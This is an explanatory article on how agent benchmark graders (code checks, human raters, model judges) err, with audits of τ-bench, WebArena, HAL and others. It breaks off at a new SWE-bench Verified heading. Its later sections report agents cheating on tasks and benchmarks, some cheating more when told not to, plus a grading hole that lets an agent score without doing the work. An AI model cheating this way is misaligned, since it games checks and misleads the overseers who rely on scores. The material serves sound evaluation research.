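# How the results of AI agent benchmarks are checked: programs, people and model judges

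## How an agent gets its score, and how a grader can be tested

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, and an agent's main score is the share it completed. To produce that score, a grader decides whether each of hundreds or thousands of attempts succeeded. The grader may be fixed code, a person, or a second language model that reads a record of the attempt.

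Graders of all three kinds make mistakes, and these make scores wrong even when the rest of the benchmark is sound. To test a grader, researchers have people judge a sample of attempts without seeing the grader's verdicts, then count how often the people and the grader disagree.

### One cancellation, three graders

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent at the help desk of an invented airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent has a policy document and a set of functions that read or change the booking database. Under the policy, a customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a business ticket can still be cancelled, but an economy ticket can be cancelled only if the customer has travel insurance and a reason that the insurance covers. The cancellation function doesn't check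 these rules, so it will also carry out cancellations that the policy forbids.

Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket two weeks ago, without insurance, and now writes that plans have changed. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, calls a function that looks up the booking, and gets back the cabin class, the date of purchase and a "no" under insurance. The only correct course is to refuse. But say the agent calls the cancelling function anyway. The database records the cancellation, the agent promises a refund within seven business days, the customer says thank you, and the conversation ends. That is one run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task. The record of what the agent saw, wrote and did is its trajectory. (The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the instructions and a limit on steps, is the scaffold.)

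τ-bench comes with a programmatic grader, meaning one that runs fixed code. For each task, the benchmark stores a reference answer, which here is a list of the changes the database should show at the end. For this task the list is empty. The code compares the final database with the expected one, finds a cancellation that should not exist, and fails the run. When the customer needs information such as a price, the code also searches the agent's messages for that string of characters, but it does not otherwise read the conversation. If the ticket had been a business one and the agent had cancelled it without first asking the customer to confirm, the agent would have broken the policy and the code would still have passed it. Yao and colleagues concede that full marks may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

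Code can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the stored answer allowed for, but the check marked the attempt as a failure.

A person grading the cancellation can read the conversation and the list of function calls, look up the booking and consult the policy. They can notice problems that nobody wrote code to check for, like a missing confirmation or a false statement about the refund. But the work is slow, and the person has to read the policy correctly. Someone who assumes that frequent flyers get an exception, which the policy rules out, will pass a run that should fail.

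A model judge is a language model with a prompt that asks whether the run succeeded. Its designer chooses what else goes in the prompt, usually the trajectory or a shortened version of it, and sometimes the policy. In our example, the trajectory is a courteous conversation with a satisfied customer, and the facts that decide whether the run succeeded are a purchase date and one word in the output of a function call. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a run of this kind, which the database comparison marked as a failure and the model judge marked as a success.

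Anthropic describes code graders as cheap and repeatable but brittle, model judges as flexible but in need of calibration against people, and human graders as the "gold standard" but slow and expensive. The first two descriptions hold up well, but the third needs qualifying, as explained below.

### Where the model judge came from

Model judges were first used to grade chat answers. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. They then asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a human voter picked the same answer 85% of the time, while two human voters did so 81% of the time.

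Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's preference changed when the two answers swapped places. Including both lowers agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people (guessing would give 33%). So the finding that made the method popular, over 80% agreement, applies to pairs on which both judges had a clear preference. With either way of counting, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

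The same experiments found a weakness that matters more for agents. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as right. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 solved each problem first and was then given its own solution as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20.

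A chat answer is easier for a model judge to grade than an agent's run. The whole answer fits in the prompt, and nothing outside the text needs checking. The standard is also human preference, so the answer most people prefer counts as the better one. An agent's run may last dozens of steps, each with a full web page or a screen of program output, so designers of judges usually leave out most of the intermediate pages. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with model judges on web tasks. The experts could go through every screenshot and open the website itself, while the judge that the researchers designed was given only the agent's steps and the last page. A single forbidden action among forty proper ones can also decide the verdict on a run. And much of the text given to the judge is the agent's own description of what it did, similar to the material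 that misled GPT-4 on the maths questions.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A benchmark can go wrong in its tasks as well as in its grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, and turns its findings into a checklist for benchmark builders. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader returns "pass" if and only if the agent completed the task.

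The forbidden cancellation shows how task validity can fail. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that sends empty replies and never looks anything up will pass. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, and it passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The code checked the state of the database correctly every time, but an agent could pass some tasks without knowing anything about airline tickets.

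Their example for outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which agents repair faults in real software. Unit tests, which are small programs that run the repaired code and check the results, decide whether the repair worked. If the tests miss an unusual case, a patch can pass them all without fixing the fault. The grader has then passed a run that failed, which is called a false pass. A false fail is the reverse, as with the loophole that Opus 4.5 found.

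Engineers who re-graded the runs would find the bad patch. They might well miss the do-nothing agent, because a person who checks only whether the booking was left alone will agree with the code. High agreement between a grader and people is therefore evidence for outcome validity, but rather weak evidence for task validity.

### What makes a check independent

A second grading of an agent's run is useful only if it could reach a different result from the first. The grader should therefore not use the same model as the agent, rely on the agent's account of events, or see the verdict being tested.

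Using the same model as agent and judge is a problem because similar models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), every model that served as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, since it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Some judges also inflated the scores of other models from the same company. Barring a model from judging itself does not remove the effect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), all nine judges tested on exam questions gave higher scores to models whose pattern of answers was closer to their own.

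Adding more judges also helps less than one would hope, because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap in a panel of nine judges on 1,000 items. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *r*, the panel carries about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

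Even a judge from an unrelated company can fail if it has only the agent's messages, because it is then grading the agent's own account of what happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. The database comparison in τ-bench is crude, but it is better on this point because it checks the outcome.

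The last condition concerns the test of the grader. A human reference label must be a verdict by someone who has not seen the grader's, because people who know what the grader decided will drift towards it. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate this, although they present the result as a point in favour of GPT-4. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4's reasoning may have included something they had missed, but a study that collected its human votes this way could lose a third of the disagreements, and its agreement rate would partly reflect GPT-4's influence on the voters.

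### People are graders too

Blind labels can still be wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than the user asked, a person graded ten transcripts for each of several model judges without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge, which looked for agents that change files when the user only asked a question, agreed with the person on seven of the ten. In the other three, the agent had edited something harmless, such as a comment in the code, and the researchers concluded that the person had misread the grading instructions. They may be right, but they had built the judge and knew both verdicts when they decided this, so their review was not blind.

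*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested more carefully whether the measured gap between two model judges came from the judges or from bad labels in the benchmarks used to test them. From a set of 990 items, human graders who couldn't see the labels regraded every item on which at least one judge had disagreed with the label, plus a control sample on which both had agreed with it. Correcting the labels widened the gap by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. Two passes of human grading still differed on 39 items, and one of the researchers had to settle them.

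Specialists disagree at a similar level on agent runs. Lù and colleagues had a second expert regrade one batch of web runs, and the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time. With about one run in ten in dispute, some of a model judge's apparent errors must be noise in the labels. No grader is correct by definition, but human labels are used as the reference because people can look at more of the evidence and talk through hard cases. When a study reports how often its annotators agreed, readers can judge how far to trust the labels.

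### The two-by-two table

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example of 1,000 runs, each with a human reference label and a grader's verdict.

| | People: succeeded | People: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 285 (*a*) | 140 (*b*) | 425 |
| **Grader: fail** | 15 (*c*) | 560 (*d*) | 575 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 140 are false passes and the 15 are false fails. All the usual measures come from these four cells.

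| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the grader's passes that are real successes | *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 285 / 425 | 67% |
| Recall | share of real successes that the grader passes | *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 285 / 300 | 95% |
| False-pass rate | share of failed runs that the grader passes | *b* / (*b* + *d*) = 140 / 700 | 20% |
| Raw agreement | share of runs with the same verdict from both | (*a* + *d*) / all = 845 / 1,000 | 84.5% |
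| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.845 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) | 0.67 |

The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the grader passed. The 140 failed runs that the grader passed make up 20% of the failures, 33% of the grader's passes and 14% of all runs, so a "false positive rate" reported without its denominator could be any of these.

Kappa adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance. If the grader handed out its 425 passes at random, both sides would say "pass" on 0.425 × 0.30 = 12.75% of runs and "fail" on 0.575 × 0.70 = 40.25%, so they would agree on 53% by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus that 53%, divided by the largest possible gain over chance, which here is 47 percentage points. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

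Kappa can reveal that a judge is useless even when raw agreement is high. Suppose 80 of 100 runs succeed and the judge passes all 100. It agrees with people on the 80 successes, so raw agreement is 80%. Expected agreement by chance is 1.00 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20, also 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0. The judge's recall is 100% and its precision is 80%. Of the other measures in the table, only the false-pass rate, at 100%, reveals the problem.

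Kappa, like precision, has the drawback that it changes with the agent even if the judge stays the same. If recall stays at 95% and the false-pass rate at 20%, but only 100 of the 1,000 runs succeed, the judge passes 95 real successes and 180 failures. Precision drops from 67% to 35% and kappa from 0.67 to 0.42. Precision measured on strong agents is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's precision on weak ones. Recall and the false-pass rate carry over better from one agent to another, but this depends heavily on the judge treating different agents' runs alike.

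### What grader errors do to a score

The benchmark publishes only the top row of the table, the 425 passes. In general, if *p* is the true success rate,

observed pass rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-pass rate.

With *p* = 30%, recall of 95% and a false-pass rate of 20%, the reported score is 0.285 + 0.140 = 0.425, or 42.5%, although the agent completed only 30% of its tasks. The judge misses only 5% of real successes, but it also passes 20% of failures, and there are more than twice as many failures as successes.

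Whether a judge overstates or understates an agent's score depends on how good the agent is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction at a true pass rate equal to the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. For the judge above, that is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. This judge overstates true rates below 80% and understates those above it, so a true 90% appears as 87.5%. It also shrinks every true difference between two agents to a fraction equal to recall minus the false-pass rate. Here that fraction is 0.75, so a real ten-point lead appears as 7.5 points.

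Since the formula is a straight line, it can be run backwards:

*p* = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (recall − false-pass rate).

Here (0.425 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a compact derivation for model judges.

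In practice the two error rates are estimates from a sample of human-labelled runs, and dividing by 0.75 enlarges their sampling error. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives 30% plus or minus about 9 points for the example. Nearly three quarters of that variance comes from uncertainty about the false-pass rate, so for an agent that fails most of its tasks, extra labelling helps most on failed runs. A worse judge widens the interval, and as recall and false-pass rate approach each other, the divisor approaches zero and the interval grows without limit.

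### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates apply to the agent being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of successes and failures changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a run truly succeeded. That is a strong assumption, because agents differ in how they describe their failures, and a judge that relies on those descriptions will have different error rates for different agents.

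Suppose agent A is the one above, with a true success rate of 30% and an observed rate of 42.5%. Agent B succeeds on only 25% of tasks, but it ends its failed runs with confident summaries, and the judge passes 40% of those runs. B's observed rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 53.75%, which puts the weaker agent 11 points ahead. Correcting B's score with the error rates measured on A gives (0.5375 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 45%, against 30% for A, so the correction increases the false lead from 11 points to 15. Using B's own error rates would give the correct 25%.

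Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that is considerably worse. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3, so the whole interval favoured the wrong model. Recall minus false-pass rate, which would be 0 for a judge guessing at random, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

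Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Another estimator, PPI++, starts with the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It identified the correct winner but made the lead about three times too large. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate and weakening the claim.

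These were exam answers, which are far shorter than an agent's run, and there is no obvious reason why a judge's error rates would vary less across agents than they did across two chat models. Ranking agents with a model judge therefore needs a labelled sample of runs from each agent, because a single validation figure for the judge, however good, does not establish which of two agents is better.

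## Ten benchmarks and two leaderboards: programmatic checks that failed

A fault in grading code affects every run that triggers it, and the resulting scores look normal. Two audits looked for such faults. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues examined the tasks and grading rules of ten well-known benchmarks. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) took the grading rules as given and recomputed parts of two public leaderboards to check whether the published numbers followed from the rules.

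### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected the benchmarks that eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, used when announcing new models between January 2024 and March 2025. Adding benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences brought the total to 78. Most of these only ask a model to answer a question or write a short program, so the researchers narrowed the list to 17 that involve many steps.

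They then wrote the checklist, drawing on faults others had reported, good practice in fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. It has 43 yes-or-no items: ten on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If a benchmark searches an agent's reply for a phrase, one item is whether the search copes with the word "not"; if it runs unit tests, one item is whether a person has verified them.

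The team applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks and, when they found a fault, tried to measure how much it changed scores. Seven benchmarks failed at least one item on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten failed at least one on reporting.

These counts include faults of very different severity. MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, is among the seven with task validity faults only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is among them because an agent could have every task marked as solved without solving any. Only Cybench, a set of security exercises, got full marks on both kinds of validity. Reporting faults were more consistent across the benchmarks, with nine of the ten lacking any measure of statistical significance and nine lacking the score of a trivial agent, which is about the easiest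 test a benchmark builder can run.

### What the do-nothing agent scores

τ-bench shows what that cheap test can uncover. The do-nothing agent that passes 38% of the airline tasks also passes 6% of the retail tasks. A second trivial agent, which sends the customer the entire contents of the database, also passes the few tasks where the code only searches the reply for a string. It reaches 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

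τ-bench has a stricter measure that ought to expose bad agents: the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of *k* attempts. An ordinary agent's score drops as *k* grows, because sooner or later it slips up. The do-nothing agent never slips up, so it keeps its 38% for any *k*.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of 38%, which is too strong if taken as an amount to subtract from every agent's score, because an agent that looks up the booking, reads the policy and refuses the customer deserves its pass. The 38% works better as a floor. An agent that scores 60%, for instance, has some unknown number of passes that needed no knowledge of the policy.

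The paper also classifies this fault inconsistently. Its introduction gives the do-nothing agent as the main example of poor task validity, but the detailed findings list it under outcome validity, as a case of reference answers that are too easy to match. The item-by-item assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity. Both classifications are defensible, and a builder could either drop such tasks or keep them and also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer no.

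### Text matching and a model judge on WebArena

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, such as a clone of Reddit. It grades them with exact text matching, a search for a phrase within the reply, comparison of end states, and a model judge. Zhu and colleagues found that the phrase search ignores everything else in the reply, so an agent can pad its answer with irrelevant material and still pass. The model judge accepts an empty reply on tasks that have no answer. They estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

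That is small next to the 38% floor on τ-bench, but one of their examples is an obvious mistake. The task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53. The model judge passed this answer, though a simple search for "63" would have rejected it.

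The main text's further claim that nobody had validated this judge is shaky. The same paper's item-by-item assessment gives WebArena the point for validation, because the benchmark's makers had measured the judge's accuracy in an appendix. The judge does fail the item on resistance to manipulation. Both results could easily be right, because a judge can agree well with people on ordinary replies and still accept an empty one.

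### Thin tests and changing websites

In KernelBench, an agent writes GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. A kernel has to produce the same results as an existing implementation, and preferably run faster. The benchmark checks the results by fuzz testing, which means running both programs on random inputs and comparing the outputs. The numbers in the inputs vary, but their shape and memory layout are always the same, so a kernel that breaks on any other shape still passes.

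On some tasks, the check could hardly detect an error. One task takes the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one, so the correct answer over *n* numbers is 1/*n* whatever the inputs are.

Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level and had the model o3-mini look for flaws and write tests that would expose them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than under the original check. How much of that difference counts as error depends on the kernels' intended use. A kernel that handles only one shape is a failure if it's meant to replace a general-purpose function, but it might be fine for a user who only needs that shape.

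SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not properly separate the agent's workspace from the tests that grade the agent's work. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. Their result is not evidence that any published score was obtained this way.

OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, has the opposite problem. Some of its browser tasks use live websites, and the grading code searches the pages for particular elements by name. When the sites were redesigned, the code could no longer find those elements, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on that part of the benchmark. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so their figure is the largest possible loss and assumes that the agent would otherwise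 have passed every broken task.

### Correcting for wrong reference answers on BIRD

BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries, also marks correct answers wrong. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The grader compares each query's results with those of a single reference query, so it rejects one of these two queries.

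A re-check of 500 BIRD tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this figure to show how a benchmark could report its own unreliability. They take the top system's published 74.9%, assume that 11.65% of its passes and 11.65% of its fails are wrong, and get

0.749 × 0.8835 + 0.251 × 0.1165 = 69.1%.

With sampling error, the range is 66.8% to 71.4%, and the top system could belong anywhere from first place to thirteenth.

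Publishing such a range is a good idea, but this one may point the wrong way. Suppose instead that the grader errs on 11.65% of true successes and 11.65% of true failures. The correction formula from the previous section then gives

(0.749 − 0.1165) / (0.8835 − 0.1165) = 82.5%.

The same error rate can lower the score by six points or raise it by eight, depending on what it is a percentage of. A wrong reference query will fail a correct answer more often than it will pass a wrong one, so the true scores are probably higher than the published ones.

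### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that some of them had built. It tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, and its grader checks whether any of several kinds of attack has succeeded.

For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without the database executing it, and this inflated scores by 32.5%. The researchers suspected another bug when agents in trial runs kept passing one kind of attack, even though the task was hard. The check also counted something an agent could do without attacking the application. After the researchers fixed this, success rates dropped by 10%.

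Together, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed this. Among these benchmarks, only this one had outside specialists look at its corrected results. Looking for suspiciously regular passes should also work on benchmarks whose builders don't know where the fault might be.

### HAL: a scaffold graded in half of its runs

A benchmark with sound tasks and grading rules can still produce wrong scores if the surrounding software applies the rules incorrectly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a shared system for running agents on many benchmarks, and its maintainers publish the full trajectories. Liu recomputed HAL's scores from these files without running any agents.

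HAL has results for nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to this benchmark, and Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for any benchmark. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference answer involves reading or changing the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. This suggests that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

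The actual cause was the way Generalist says goodbye:

1. τ-bench compares the databases only after a conversation has formally ended. It ends when the agent uses a closing tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. Generalist works through the task in a loop of its own, sends the customer one closing message and exits.
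3. The simulated customer usually does not answer that message with the stop signal.
4. Without a formal ending, the comparison never takes place. HAL stores the run with a score of zero, exactly as if the grader had failed it.

The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but 51% of Generalist's. A step limit cannot explain the difference, because the ungraded runs had a median length of nine actions, far below any limit.

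Liu graded the missing runs offline by replaying each agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the benchmark's environment and then applying the benchmark's own comparison. Generalist's accuracy over all its models rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, eliminating the 13-point gap between them.

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
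|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Each Generalist figure rests on only 40 to 82 runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Generalist still scores lower for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but the gap is usually much smaller. The archive holds 27 complete passes through the benchmark under these two scaffolds, and grading everything reverses the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs of passes.

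Most of Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference answer only reads the database. τ-bench passes any run on such a task that leaves the database unchanged, so the do-nothing agent would pass too. The grader treats Tool-Calling's runs the same way, so the comparison between the scaffolds is now fair, but Generalist may not have solved all those tasks.

The evidence is firmer for tasks that require a change to the database, where Generalist's score rises from 28% to 33%. In each of the 23 ungraded runs that now pass, the agent's own tool calls include the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

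The offline method seems reliable enough to support this. On runs that already had a score, it gave the same score for 97% of Tool-Calling's and 84% of Generalist's. In nearly all of the Generalist disagreements, the original grader had passed a run that the offline check failed, so the corrected figures may be a little low for Generalist. Liu also had to correct a silent error in the first version of the audit, from September 2026. That version wrongly counted 73 Generalist runs as ungraded because it looked for signs of grading only at the end of each record.

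### The grader's actions in the agent's record

Those signs of grading should not have been in the record. τ-bench works out what the database should look like by resetting the data and replaying the reference actions through the same environment the agent used. The environment adds every action to a single list, and HAL saved that whole list, including the reference actions, as the agent's actions.

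Liu found reference actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these records the agent had not called any tool, yet the record contains the complete correct sequence of actions. A person or a model judge who graded from such a record would see a nearly perfect run. The recorded actions are also a poor guide to the score that the run received. Among records whose reference answer has at least two actions besides the closing one, replaying the recorded actions reproduces the score in 70% of cases, compared with 92% when the grader's actions are removed.

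HAL's cost figures had a similar fault. Its logging software recorded many model calls twice, once in an outer layer and once in an inner one, and HAL added up both. Of 134 complete passes with logs, 70 showed exactly double the real usage and 46 were correct. The leaderboard lists one run of Claude Opus 4.1 through the airline tasks at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. Because the error doubled the costs of some agents and not others, it distorts the cost comparison between them.

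### Old runs under new graders

The maintainers of τ²-bench sometimes revise its grading code, and provide a command that re-scores saved trajectories under the new code. Liu ran public files through four versions of the grader and found that re-scoring can change the models' ranking even when it works as intended.

Release 1.0.1 corrected the grader for the banking tasks. The maintainers announced it and warned that old and new banking scores were not comparable. In the files that Liu re-scored, no pass turned into a fail. The fix still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 submissions on the leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Flash went from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

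Release 1.0.0 had changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The list of changes included this, but no warning that older and newer scores might not be comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in score ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

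A bug in the re-scoring command gave four telecom files the wrong scores. Some telecom files come from agents that worked without a simulated customer, and the command identifies these files by the agent's name. In four of them the name was slightly different, so the command rebuilt the wrong environment, without the customer's tools, and many of the recorded actions had no effect. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command gave warnings about individual calls but then printed the final scores as if they were normal.

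In each case, the score changed without any change in the agent's behaviour. A reader who sees only the leaderboard cannot distinguish the three cases.

### What the maintainers did, and what has been repaired

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all of them on their own archive and added notes to the leaderboard, dated 5 October. The notes describe Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, tell users to strip the reference actions before analysing the trajectories, and acknowledge that the costs are too high by varying amounts. The maintainers responded quickly and candidly, but the leaderboard still shows the wrong numbers beside the notes, and files downloaded before October don't include the notes.

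τ-bench and τ²-bench have been slower to react. As of 3 November, their maintainers had not replied to the issues that Liu filed, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

τ²-bench's maintainers have nonetheless done the best-documented repairs in this group. They rewrote the criteria for the 14 airline tasks, leaving the database and the policy alone, and they corrected the banking grader and published the leaderboard as it stood before and after. Since release 2.0.0 they have kept new results on a separate tab, under a warning not to compare them with older ones. WebArena and OSWorld also have corrected editions, called WebArena Verified and OSWorld-Verified. A score on any of these benchmarks is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher names the version.

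Liu proposes a few more things that leaderboards could publish with little extra work. The most useful is probably the share of runs that the grader scored. Readers who saw "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have known not to rely on the comparison between Generalist and Tool-Calling. Such reporting seems to be rare, as Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories in which not one reported its failed or skipped runs. Liu also wants leaderboards to label every recorded action with who took it and to list the verdicts that changed in each re-scoring.

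### Models cheat at very different rates

A weak check does more harm when agents exploit it, and some models do so far more than others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of cheating on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

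The company behind a model only roughly predicts how often the model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, a small fraction of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the models that cheated least is uncertain. Imprecision of that size could not explain the difference between rates of 0.8% and 62.8%.

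A grader's false-pass rate may then differ from model to model, which can give the weaker agent the higher benchmark score, as it did with agents A and B in the previous section. Testing the grader only on an honest agent's runs would not reveal this, because the grader may make few mistakes on those runs.

Gray Swan's cheating rates are not false-pass rates, because a grader may catch an agent that cheats and because, according to Faisal, cheating also includes overstepping bounds while doing the job. A model's cheating rate in these 25 scenarios may also be a poor guide to its rate on τ-bench.

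*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, provides more direct evidence. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every run individually. On average the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the check's precision was 63%. One model never cheated in the standard condition, while the worst-affected model's score was about five times what it should have been. A ranking by pass rate would therefore partly reflect how often each model cheated.

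The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the agents' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The scores were still not safe to compare, because eight models passed some exercises by cheating and four models cheated more when told not to.

Kouremetis contrasts these results with earlier, much more reassuring audits of Cybench, the benchmark that got full marks for validity in the 2025 checklist. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs. The figures differ partly because NIST's is a share of all logs, while Kouremetis's headline figure of 37.1% is a share of passes. NIST also searched historical logs that had been produced for other purposes. The checklist score describes how the benchmark was built, and newer models with other tools may get around a check that held up well against older ones.

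Audits for cheating can miss cases too. NIST had people confirm every successful case that its search tool found, which guards against false accusations but doesn't catch cases the tool missed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes using a language model to read trajectories and flag cheating. The institute tested this monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. If a monitor misses some models' cheating more than others', removing the runs it flags will still leave the ranking skewed.

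## SWE-bench Verified: unit tests compared with the judgement of engineers

A grader can run as its builders intended and still give wrong results because its tests check too little or require too much. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark from the first section, has both problems. Scores on its 500 tasks became a standard part of AI companies' model announcements after its release in August 2024. Researchers have looked for false passes and false fails in it, and engineers have reviewed its tasks, tests and the patches that agents wrote.

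### How the hidden tests decide

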